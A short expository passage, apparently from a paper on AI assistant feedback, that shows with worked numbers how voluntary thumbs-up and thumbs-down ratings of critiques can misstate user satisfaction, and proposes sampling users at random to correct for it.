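Everyone in the study rates every critique, but most users of an AI assistant never rate a response, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 authors receive an accurate critique, and 600 value it while 400 resent it. If 2% of those who value it click thumbs up and 10% of those who resent it click thumbs down, the developer sees 12 positive ratings and 40 negative ones. Only 23% of the ratings are positive, although 60% of the authors valued the critique.

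The error can also go the other way. If the same two percentages are reversed, because offended users close the window and grateful ones leave a rating, 88% of the ratings will be positive. A penalty estimated in the study would correct neither figure, because it measures how people rate a critique, not whether they rate it.

The developer can ask a random sample of users for ratings and offer a small reward for answering. Comparing these ratings with the voluntary clicks would show how much the clicks misrepresent users in general. The developer should also record who stops using the assistant after a harsh critique, since those users can't answer the request.
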